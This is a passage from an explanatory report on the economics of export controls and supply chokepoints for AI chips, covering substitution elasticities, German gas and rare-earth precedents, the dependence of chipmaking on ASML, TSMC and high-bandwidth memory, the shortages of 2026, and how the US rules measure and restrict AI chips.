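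Their calculation has two sectors, finance (e = 1.78) and all other goods and services combined (e = 6). If a target buys half its supply abroad and the dominant country controls 90% of that half, a dollar of spending on finance gives the dominant country about nine times as much power as a dollar spent on other things. Most countries spend little on financial services, but the United States and its allies control more than 80% or 90% of the foreign supply in many of them. Clayton and colleagues conclude that the American side gets an outsized share of its power from finance, while nearly all of China's comes from manufacturing.

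In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, the same economists stress how quickly this power declines when an alternative appears. They judge that a country has almost no choice but to accept the terms of a supplier with 95% of an input, but has meaningful options if the supplier's share is 85%. At an elasticity of 3, the formula gives price factors of 4.5 and 2.6 for these shares. The economists also judge that most threats are weak, because the country making them controls too little of the supply or the target can easily find substitutes. A related measure, in *International Power* (2025), averages the target's import shares across sectors and gives less weight to sectors with a high trade elasticity, where buyers can readily change suppliers.

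Estimates this broad are of little direct use for AI chips. Clayton and colleagues put chips in the same sector as food and furniture, and they acknowledge that broad categories can hide high Chinese shares in products such as rare earths. Their model also describes threats, which work best if the dominant country never has to carry them out, whereas the chip controls withhold the chips to slow the buyer down. The formula still helps because the loss that limits a coercer's demands is the same loss that the controls try to cause.

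### Time, tariffs and denial

Elasticities generally rise with time, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. Moll and colleagues give the example of a glass-melting furnace, which can't switch from gas to fuel oil overnight but can with enough time, as one German furnace did. In the first weeks of a shortage, a company must rely on the equipment, contracts and skills it already has. Later it can redesign its products, retrain its staff and help new suppliers expand. For China, the largest of these slow adjustments is making more of its own chips.

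Substitution is also easier for a whole economy than for a single factory. Even if a factory needs a fixed amount of gas per ton of output, its customers can switch to products that need less gas, and companies can import the gas-intensive part from abroad. Moll and colleagues cite a 1955 result by the economist Hendrik Houthakker, showing that companies with fixed input proportions can together form an economy with an elasticity of 1. An AI developer has similar options, such as serving a smaller model to most of its users or renting capacity in another country.

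The loss from a missing input can also grow over time if the input is durable equipment, because a factory that can't buy new machines keeps using its old ones until they wear out. Baqaee reports an estimate, made with Hannes Malmberg, that a US trade war could lower American consumption by 2.6% in the long run if the stock of buildings and equipment shrinks in response, but by only 0.6% if it stays fixed. AI chips are also durable, and developers have released frontier models using chips almost four years old, so the effects of lost purchases may build up for years even as substitution reduces them.

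In this theory, a tariff also differs from a refusal to sell because buyers can still purchase as much as they like at a higher price, which limits their loss. If a 100% tariff doubles the price of an input that makes up 1% of costs, a buyer who changes nothing pays 1% more in total, however hard the input is to replace. For an AI developer that spends half its budget on chips, the same tariff would raise total costs by at most 50%.

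A refusal to sell has no such ceiling, because the buyer can't get more of the input by paying more. If the elasticity of substitution is near zero, the buyer's output falls almost in line with its supply of the input. Buyers may still be able to pay their way around a ban that leaks. If smugglers will deliver any quantity at twice the official price, the ban costs buyers about as much as a 100% tariff, with the extra money going to the smugglers. Enforcement can therefore affect whether a ban acts like a price increase or a cut in supply, as well as how many chips it stops.

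### German gas in 2022

In early 2022 Germany bought 55% of its gas from Russia, and gas consumption was about 1% of national spending. After Russia invaded Ukraine that February, Germans argued over whether to stop buying Russian gas. The head of BASF warned that an embargo could destroy the entire economy, and studies financed by trade unions and business associations forecast output losses of 6% to 12%. A group including Moll and Schularick forecast losses of 1% to 3%, using calculations of the kind in the table.

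Even a slight ability to replace gas would greatly reduce Germany's loss from a shortfall. If Germany had no way to replace gas (an elasticity of substitution of zero), a 20% shortfall would reduce output by 20%, but with an elasticity of only 0.05 the loss would be 2.7%. A version of Baqaee and Farhi's averaging formula gives a loss of about 1% if gas imports fall by 30% and scarcity raises their share of national spending from 1.2% to 4.8%.

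Russia reduced gas deliveries to Germany from June 2022 and stopped them through Nord Stream 1, its main pipeline to the country, at the end of August. German gas consumption fell by about 20% between July 2022 and March 2023, with industry using 26% less and households 17% less. GDP grew by close to 2% in 2022 as a whole, but shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Production of chemicals, glass and other energy-intensive goods fell by up to 20%, but production in the rest of industry hardly fell. Some companies imported gas-intensive materials such as ammonia instead of making them.

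Moll and colleagues were judging their own side's forecast, and they note that actual growth isn't directly comparable with a forecast loss, which is measured against what output would have been without the cutoff. Even so, the larger forecasts look very hard to defend. Germany's growth was near zero in the following year, so a 12% loss would mean that its economy would otherwise have grown by about 12%.

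Prices helped because the government based its payments to households and companies on their past gas use, so they still gained from saving gas, as Brookings' *The power of substitution* (2023), a summary of the research, explains. Hassan pointed out in his discussion that such forecasts assume policy will preserve price signals, and that there are plenty of examples of bad policy.

How far the German result applies to chips depends mostly on the size of the shortage. Many countries sell gas, and Germany replaced much of the Russian supply through terminals in neighboring countries, so users had about a fifth less gas. At an elasticity of 0.05, the table gives a loss of 2.7% for a 20% cut and 87% for a 90% cut. The German case is therefore good evidence that a limited ability to substitute is enough to absorb a moderate shortfall, but much weaker evidence about an input that almost nobody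 else can supply.

### Rare earths in 2010 and 2025

Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, are much nearer to that extreme. Small quantities go into electric motor magnets, oil refinery catalysts, lasers and radar. A Virginia-class submarine, which costs billions of dollars, contains 4,200 kilograms of them, according to *Chained to China*, a 2025 report chapter by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. At $88 a kilogram, the August 2025 Chinese price for the rare earths used most in magnets, that quantity would cost about $370,000. Some rare earths are more expensive, but the total would still be tiny next to the submarine's price.

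In 2010 China informally stopped shipments of rare earths to Japan after a collision between a Chinese fishing boat and a Japanese coast guard ship. Japan relied on China for more than 90% of its rare earth imports. Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, studied the episode because it came close to a best case for effective sanctions, but they found that market adjustments kept the cost to Japan low.

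Some of those adjustments were simple. Refineries temporarily used other catalysts, and magnet makers changed their alloys to use less of the metals, according to *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think* in the free-market newsletter Human Progress. Smugglers carried supplies out through neighboring countries because Beijing could not police thousands of small miners. Prices soared in 2011 and soon fell back. *Trade and industrial policy in supply chains*, a study of China's 2010 restrictions, finds that they also prompted technological responses in the foreign industries that use rare earths, possibly strong enough to leave those industries better off.

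Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell slowly. Japan spent 100 billion yen, about $1.2 billion at the time, on foreign mines, stockpiles, recycling and substitutes, and still bought about 60% of its rare earths from China in 2025. The drop from 90% to 60% matters more than it may appear, because at an elasticity of 3 it halves the factor by which a complete Chinese withdrawal would multiply the price, from 3.2 to 1.6.

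China also learned from 2010. It cut its rare-earth producers from over 100 to six by 2016, partly to stop smuggling, and tightened its control of exports. By 2024 it refined 91% of the rare earths used in magnets. In April 2025, in retaliation for US tariffs, it required export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made with them. It controls 90% of the world supply of these magnets. The USCC concluded that the restrictions threatened American production of cars, weapons and medical devices, and that fear of further escalation limited Washington's choices. This is evidence of leverage, and the USCC does not estimate the lost output. Still, the episode resembles the coercion that Clayton and colleagues describe, in which a threat can bring concessions before factories close.

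### Stocks, thrift and new supply

Shortages have often cost less than people expected, and both cases support this reply to the alarming rows of the table. Companies hold stocks, use less, and find or create new suppliers, and high prices give them reason to do so. A prediction that only removes an input from today's technology leaves out these responses. German gas stores were still about 65% full at the end of the 2022–23 winter, and Moll and colleagues estimate that they would have been about 25% full even if deliveries had ended in March 2022.

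A warning also helps a country prepare. Russia began building its own payment system after Western countries imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, and Clayton and colleagues think this partly explains why the much broader financial sanctions of 2022 had a muted effect. Chinese companies have had repeated warnings about chips. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyze what companies told investors, and found that Chinese companies had responded to the US semiconductor controls by increasing research and development at home.

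The reply is strong, but each of these responses has a limit when the input is an AI chip. Stockpiled chips become outdated within a few years. American developers can economize on chips too. New supply was decisive in Germany, where ships could bring gas from other sellers within months. But a new mine takes an average of 16.5 years to go from discovery to production, according to the USCC. The time China needs to expand its chip production may matter more to the outcome than any elasticity estimated today.

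The German economy also only had to keep its output near the previous year's level, whereas a Chinese lab that wants to stay near the frontier has to match competitors whose compute grows every year.

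## Where the AI chip supply chain depends on a few firms

Compute can grow only as fast as factories make AI chips. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, counts more than 1,000 steps in the supply of advanced chips. Many of these steps have plenty of suppliers, but a few depend on three or fewer companies.

Khan calls an input a chokepoint if advanced chips require it and, for now, only the United States and its allies sell it. A fuller test requires all of the following: very few companies supply that stage of the supply chain, a buyer who loses them needs years to replace them, and a government can order them to stop selling. For example, a monopoly gives Washington little leverage if others could copy it within a year, and none if a Chinese company holds it.

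### Chip design and design software

Nvidia's data-center business, which sells AI chips and the systems and network equipment around them, took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That figure is a useful comparison for the earlier stages of the supply chain, because much of their most advanced output goes into these kinds of products.

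Chip design is a poor chokepoint because China can design its own AI chips, even if export controls deny it better American ones. Huawei's designs made up roughly 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all American, so the US government can stop the sale of their chips to China. Google's chips alone are a large part of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, an American company that turns Google's designs into finished chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their computing power equals that of 2 million Nvidia H100s, twice what was shipped in the previous quarter.

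Every chip designer, including Huawei, relies on electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of a circuit into a physical layout and checks it before manufacturing. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, too many to lay out by hand. The market leaders are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the US-based software business of the German group Siemens. Synopsys and Cadence had combined revenue of more than $12 billion in their 2025 financial years.

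A newcomer would have to write software that took the existing electronic design automation (EDA) companies about four decades to develop, then match it to each foundry's manufacturing process. The US government has shown that it can restrict sales of this software. In late May 2025 it required the EDA companies to get licences for sales to China, then dropped the requirement in early July during trade talks. Controls on software are still weaker than controls on machinery, because copies already installed in China may keep working for some time without updates. A cut-off would harm the next generation of designs more than chips already in production.

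### Lithography and other tools

Chip factories use light to print circuits on silicon wafers, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. ASML's EUV machines make light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. They steer the light with mirrors because glass lenses would absorb it.

ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or $4.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). That is about 4% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in roughly the same three months. ASML (2026) expects total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for all of 2026, which is less than half of Nvidia's data-center revenue in that single quarter. Each machine prints chips for many years, so one quarter's sales understate the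 equipment in use, but much of that equipment makes chips for phones and PCs rather than for AI.

A rival to ASML would have to reproduce the light source, a very large network of specialised suppliers, and the mirrors, which the German company Zeiss polishes to almost atomic smoothness. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with the machines only in 2019. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that once led lithography, never brought an EUV machine to market. ASML has shipped no EUV machines to China because the Dutch government withholds the licence. EUV therefore meets all three conditions more clearly than any other stage.

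Older lithography machines meet these conditions only in part. China accounted for 23% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, buying machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, the generation before EUV. Factories also need tools that deposit thin films on the wafer, etch patterns into them and look for defects. The main suppliers are the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group study, that foreign toolmakers still have about three quarters of the Chinese market. But Chinese companies have become real competitors in etching and deposition, which makes those tools easier to replace than lithography machines.

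The supply of advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which the machines print, is also concentrated, and Japanese companies make most of it. Photoresist costs very little compared with the chips, but a factory cannot print a pattern without it.

### The foundry

Most AI chip designers own no factories and have TSMC make their chips. TSMC's revenue was $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 68% of it came from high-performance computing, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. That is about $32 billion, equal to 30% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, although the category also includes chips for other demanding computers.

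TSMC had 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce reported in *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (The Tribune, 2026). These shares count every kind of chip, so they make SMIC look nearly equal to Samsung and badly understate TSMC's position in AI. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of capacity in the 3- and 5-nanometer generations, which were used to make the leading AI chips of 2025. The nanometer figures are names for generations of manufacturing, and smaller numbers are newer. Goujon and colleagues estimate that TSMC's capacity in generations below 7 nanometers alone is more than 11 times the 7-nanometer capacity of Huawei and SMIC.

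A company trying to match TSMC would need a great deal of money. TSMC spent $40.6 billion on factories and equipment in the first nine months of 2026. Achieving a high yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work, is harder, and engineers do it by finding faults over thousands of wafers. GlobalFoundries, the largest American contract chipmaker, stopped trying to make the most advanced chips in 2018 and stayed at 12 nanometers, as Khan recounts. Even TSMC took more than four years after announcing its first advanced factory in Arizona to reach volume production there, with a process it had already mastered in Taiwan. This evidence suggests that a buyer who lost access to TSMC would wait many years for an equal supplier. Taiwan's government can restrict what TSMC makes for Chinese customers, and American export rules also apply to the company because its factories use American tools.

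### High-bandwidth memory

An AI chip can multiply numbers faster than ordinary memory can deliver them. High-bandwidth memory solves this by stacking chips of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. The maker thins eight or more DRAM chips, connects them with thousands of vertical wires and ships the stack to be mounted beside the processor.

The South Korean firms SK hynix and Samsung had 50% and 33% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and the American firm Micron had 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The shares sum to 101% because of rounding. Epoch AI uses Micron's figures for the size of the whole HBM market, which were $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

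The investment bank Bernstein estimates HBM revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, according to the Korean news article *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). If Micron kept its share, the market was worth about $20 billion, a little under a fifth of Nvidia's data-center revenue. The estimate is rough because Bernstein worked from export statistics. Bernstein's growth rates imply that the two Korean companies had almost equal HBM revenue in the second quarter, but the market shares for that quarter put SK hynix about 50% ahead.

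Even experienced memory makers struggle with HBM. Samsung, the biggest producer of DRAM, had only 21% of HBM revenue in early 2026. SK hynix then had trouble with data signals in the newest generation, HBM4, which delayed its customers' approval and pushed mass production into the third quarter. The time China has needed to develop its ordinary DRAM, which doesn't require HBM's stacking, may be the best guide to how long a newcomer would need. China depended entirely on foreign memory suppliers in 2015, and its leading DRAM company, CXMT, now ships products two to three years behind the best, according to Goujon and colleagues.

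Ordinary DRAM is also concentrated but doesn't meet all three conditions. The top four companies had 38%, 29%, 21% and 9% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 0.28, above the OECD's threshold of 0.2. But the company with 9% is CXMT, a Chinese firm, so no foreign government can cut China off from DRAM. HBM has an index of about 0.39 and no established Chinese producer, and it meets all three conditions for now.

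### Advanced packaging

An AI chip's processor and memory stacks must sit close together, with far denser wiring than a circuit board allows. TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon that carries short connections between them. TSMC controls essentially all CoWoS capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, so packaging is even more concentrated than the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

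Packaging capacity is also quicker to expand. TSMC could package roughly 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, about a fivefold rise. Packaging needs no EUV machines, and other companies, including Intel and Taiwan's ASE, offer comparable methods. A well-funded rival would still have to learn to join large chips without ruining them, and each failure also wastes expensive memory. One supplier dominates packaging and a government can cut off access to it, but a determined buyer could probably replace that supplier sooner than the foundry or the memory suppliers.

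### Networking and CUDA

The chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so a slow network leaves them idle. Nvidia sells its own links between neighboring chips, called NVLink, and in 2020 it bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of network equipment, for about $7 billion. Many data centers instead use Ethernet, an open standard, with switching chips from Broadcom and others.

Export controls on networking equipment would not be an effective lever against China. Huawei was a major maker of network equipment long before it made AI chips, and Chinese companies such as Innolight are among the largest makers of the parts that convert electrical signals to light. China also dominates the supply of germanium, a metal used in optical fiber, and Goujon and colleagues judge that production elsewhere is too small to compete at scale. China could therefore restrict this part of the supply chain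 itself.

The last dependence is on software that developers are used to. CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, is a set of programming tools and libraries for its chips. Most AI researchers write in PyTorch, a free toolkit that uses CUDA libraries for the heavy calculations, and Nvidia has tuned those libraries for each generation of hardware. A developer who moves to another maker's chips must find or write replacements, fix new errors and recover the lost speed. AMD has worked on its rival software, ROCm, since 2016 and still has fewer users. A company with enough engineers can do without CUDA, as Google has done for years by training its models on its own chips and software.

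Nvidia gives CUDA away, so its share of trade is zero. Some of its value probably shows up in Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, which was 74.8% in the latest quarter, although scarce supply and good chips also raise that margin. A government can't easily withhold software that anyone can download, and CUDA is of little use without Nvidia's chips. CUDA therefore fails the test by itself, but it makes losing Nvidia's chips more damaging, because it makes them harder to replace with Huawei's. This effect may fade. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that the controls would drive Chinese developers to build rival software, and each team that switches makes it easier for the next.

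| Stage | Leading suppliers | Recent sales | Chokepoint against China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, AMD, Amazon | $107.6 billion a quarter (Nvidia data center) | No, Huawei designs its own chips |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | over $12 billion a year (Synopsys and Cadence) | Mostly, though installed copies may keep working |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | $4.6 billion a quarter | Yes |
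| Foundry, newest generations | TSMC, about 90% | $46.7 billion a quarter (all of TSMC) | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | about $20 billion a quarter | Yes |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, nearly all CoWoS | part of TSMC's revenue | Partly, as capacity can grow fast |
| Networking | Nvidia, Broadcom | largely within the suppliers' totals | No, Chinese suppliers are strong |
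| CUDA | Nvidia | none | Not by itself |

### The shortages of 2026 and why they move

The parts of a given AI chip cannot replace one another. A factory with plenty of processors and no memory makes no AI chips, so output follows the scarcest part:

finished chips = the smallest of (processors available, memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip, packaging slots)

If suppliers have enough processors for 100 chips, memory for 80 and packaging for 60, they can finish 60 chips. If the packaging company doubles its capacity to 120, output rises only to 80, because memory becomes the limit. This is a CES production function with zero elasticity of substitution, meaning that extra capacity at one stage can't make up for a shortage at another. The limiting stage changes over time because high prices draw investment to it until another stage is scarcer.

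Events since 2024 have followed that pattern, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC's expansion relieved that limit, and HBM became the main one during 2025.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) tightened partly because newer AI chips use more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two thirds of the component cost of an AI chip, up from half at the start of 2024.

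The same four companies took over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity in 2025 but only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers, by one Epoch AI estimate. Epoch AI's explorer shows 80% to 85% for CoWoS after the shortage there eased. Nvidia's share of HBM alone rose from roughly 45% at the start of 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI infers these amounts from revenue, chip specifications and assumed yields because nobody publishes them. The figures are uncertain enough that in about 5% of its simulations for 2025, the four companies use more HBM than the world produced. Such errors are still too small to erase the gap between the companies' shares of memory and of processor wafers.

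That contrast also explains why processor wafers limited AI chip output less than HBM did. AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers for capacity at existing factories. HBM goes almost entirely into AI chips, so designers had almost no one to outbid and could get more only if production expanded.

Epoch AI's series ends with 2025, according to its *AI chip components documentation*, so evidence for 2026 comes mainly from the companies and market researchers. Memory supply remained very tight. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity grew from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers that cover at least half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the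 third quarter of 2026* (2026). Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines.

The shortage has spread to ordinary memory, which is made in the same factories. DRAM revenue reached $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 after American cloud companies ordered extra server memory and drove up prices (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). HBM made up about a tenth of that revenue. While SK hynix waited for approval of its HBM4, it moved part of its capacity to ordinary DRAM, so a delay in one product can change what the factories make.

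Processor production may be the next limit. TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometer lines were full in the second quarter of 2026, and Nvidia's new Rubin chips use the 3-nanometer process, where AI will take a larger share of the wafers. ASML expects its planned output of lithography machines for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, despite plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027. Some customers already want to order machines for 2029 and 2030. A shortage of these machines would last longer than a packaging shortage, since new factories can't print their most advanced chips until the machines arrive.

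Shortages among American buyers don't necessarily match those in China. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024. In that month alone, Samsung shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks for about $1.4 billion, or about 0.05% of China's yearly goods imports. An H100 uses five stacks, so the shipment would be enough for 1.4 million chips with five stacks each, if the memory suited them. Goujon and colleagues expect HBM to limit Huawei's output once these stockpiles run out, however many processors SMIC can make.

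Scarcity also reduces the revenue that sellers lose under export controls. A memory maker that can sell every stack to American customers loses little when it turns away Chinese orders, but it may press harder for exemptions if demand falls.

### Four governments besides Washington

American companies lead in chip design and design software and supply many of the chipmaking tools. The other chokepoints are mostly abroad. EUV machines come from the Netherlands, advanced photoresist and many tools come from Japan, and most HBM comes from South Korea. The best processors are made and packaged in Taiwan.

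The supplier formula shows that the United States could do little with only its own companies. Micron has 18% of HBM revenue. If it alone stopped selling to a buyer, and the elasticity of substitution between suppliers were 3, the cost index would rise by about 10% (a factor of 0.82^(−½)). If all three makers stopped selling, the buyer would have only stocks, smuggled memory and whatever Chinese companies could produce. Khan accordingly advised the United States to avoid acting alone where other suppliers exist.

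The United States restricted sales of its chipmaking tools in October 2022, but Japan and the Netherlands did not adopt matching controls until 2023. Foreign toolmakers' sales in China grew very rapidly in 2023 and early 2024, according to Goujon and colleagues. Some of that growth came from ordinary investment in factories for older chips, which the controls did not target, but the delay also gave Chinese buyers time to stock up.

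Tools need spare parts and regular servicing, so suppliers keep some power over machines they have already sold. The MATCH Act, a bill that Congress was considering in August 2026, would press allies to stop servicing controlled equipment in Chinese factories. Without servicing, lithography, deposition and etching machines would slowly degrade and eventually fail. Foreign companies would bear much of the cost. China bought about €1.9 billion of ASML's equipment in the third quarter of 2026, or 23% of the company's equipment sales. ASML has more orders than it can fill, so it could probably sell part of the capacity it uses for Chinese orders to other customers, though some of the machines that make older chips for China have no other buyer.

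China can also put pressure on these companies. Goujon and colleagues point out that it could respond to the MATCH Act by restricting supplies of tungsten, molybdenum or rare-earth magnets, which toolmakers need. A dispute over servicing Chinese factories could then delay tools for TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix, which already can't make as many chips as their customers want.

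## How the US rules restrict AI chips

An AI chip made in Taiwan with Korean memory may need an American licence before it can go to a buyer in Shenzhen. The requirement comes from the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. BIS lists controlled products with a technical description of each. AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and the servers that contain them fall under 4A090.

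A seller compares its product with these descriptions and, if one fits, needs a licence for the countries that the entry covers. Even a chip that fits none of them may need a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List, a register of organisations that the US government considers a security risk, or if the seller knows that the chip will go into a weapons programme. BIS reviews each application under a published policy. It refuses nearly all applications under a presumption of denial, but may approve them under case-by-case review. A change of review policy can therefore allow sales of a chip to resume even though its technical classification stays the same.

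The chip controls apply most strictly to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. Since 2023 the controls have also covered companies headquartered in those places, wherever they operate, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence just as its parent would.

### How BIS measures a chip

A chip can usually do about twice as many calculations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so a limit on raw speed would depend on which kind of arithmetic the regulator chose. Total processing performance (TPP) removes most of this difference by multiplying speed by the length of the numbers:

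TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, and the 2 in the TPP formula counts both. The H100 can do about 989.5 trillion of them per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. It does half as many on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The previous generation, the A100, does 312 trillion on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of 2 × 312 × 8, or 4,992. The H20 does 148 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so its TPP is the same. These speeds are peaks claimed by the manufacturers, according to an article in National Law Review (2026), and real workloads run slower.

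BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimeters:

performance density = TPP ÷ processor area

Only silicon from 16-nanometer or newer processes counts towards the area. The H100's processor covers 814 square millimeters, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Performance density | Link to other chips, GB per second | Memory bandwidth, GB per second |
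|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

### Chips made for China

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if its arithmetic speed was at least 4,800, in the measure BIS later named TPP, and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 was just over the first threshold and exactly at the second.

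Nvidia responded by selling versions of its chips with slower links between them. In late 2022 it introduced the A800, an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second, and in 2023 the H800, an H100 with links slowed to the same speed. Both kept their full arithmetic speed and needed no licence. Slower links delay training, but engineers can reduce the delay by dividing the work differently. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. For about a year, the US rules therefore limited communication between new chips in China but barely limited their computing speed.

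The rules that BIS released on 17 October 2023 closed this gap. They dropped the link condition and required a licence for any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which covered the A800 and H800. The chip rules took effect on 16 November, according to National Law Review (2023).

BIS added performance density in 2023 to prevent a different workaround. A manufacturer could have divided the H100 into four small chips with a TPP of 3,958 each, all below the limit, and sold customers four times as many. But each chip would also have had a quarter of the area, so its density would still have been 19.4. The rule therefore also covered chips with a TPP of only 1,600 if their density was at least 5.92. For an intermediate band between these chips and the unrestricted ones, sellers had to notify BIS before shipping to China and wait for a decision. The band began at a TPP of 2,400 with a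 density of 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below two limits in the US rules. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368 against a limit of 2,400, and its performance density, or TPP per square millimeter, is 2.9 against a limit of 3.2. A chip with a TPP close to 2,400 needs at least 2,400 ÷ 3.2 = 750 square millimeters of silicon to stay below the density limit. The H20's processor has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but is the same size, so it uses as much of a wafer.

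Total processing performance (TPP) does not account for memory, which often limits the speed of inference, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. The H20 was a poor chip for training, but it could match or beat the H100 at some kinds of inference. A control based on arithmetic speed thus restricted training models more than running them.

A fixed limit also becomes more restrictive as chips improve. The H100 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, and Nvidia's newer B300, with a TPP of 54,000, has 23 times. If BIS never changed the limit again, the chips China could buy freely would fall further behind the best ones every year.

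### The foreign direct product rule

Most AI chips never pass through an American factory, so the United States needs a legal basis for controlling what a Taiwanese company ships. Under its ordinary test for foreign-made goods, the de minimis rule, American rules apply if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of a product's value, or more than 10% for a few destinations. Like trade shares, this test can understate how much a chip depends on American technology. A processor etched in Taiwan with American machines and laid out with American software may contain almost no American parts by value.

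The foreign direct product rule applies according to how an item was made, regardless of its value. A foreign-made item falls under US jurisdiction when it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or when the plant that made it relies on major equipment that is itself such a product. The item must also be of a type, or be going to a place or company, that the rule names. If TSMC uses American deposition and etching machines in Taiwan to make a controlled chip for a Chinese customer, the chip meets the production test because of the machines and needs a US licence because of its destination. The requirement applies even though none of the seller, the buyer and the goods is American.

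In 2020, the Commerce Department used a version of the rule written for Huawei to cut the company off from TSMC. BIS wrote new versions for AI chips and supercomputers in October 2022. The version for AI chips now applies to shipments anywhere in the world, and BIS kept that scope in its latest rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A foreign-made chip under American jurisdiction also stays under American jurisdiction after another company builds it into a foreign-made board or server, according to a second article in National Law Review (2026).

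Foreign companies obey largely because they need American tools, software and customers. The rule is therefore strongest at the stages of production where American toolmakers are hard to replace, and it would weaken if factories learned to do without their tools. It works badly in China, where Chinese manufacturers have little reason to cooperate and BIS can rarely inspect them.

### Tools, memory and foundries

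Restricting finished chips would achieve little if China could soon make equally good ones, so BIS also restricts the equipment and expertise needed to make them. The October 2022 rules required licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, which for processors meant the 16 or 14 nanometer generations and newer. The rules also barred American citizens and residents from supporting production at these factories without a licence, which led American toolmakers to withdraw engineers.

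BIS extended these controls on 2 December 2024. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts eight new and eight revised entries on the control list, covering tools, related software and HBM. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry, which is broader than the military reasons BIS stressed in 2022. The package added two foreign direct product rules, one for foreign-made chipmaking tools going to China and one for tools going to certain Chinese companies on the Entity List. BIS exempted tools from Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls, so the new rules mainly affected producers in places such as South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia.

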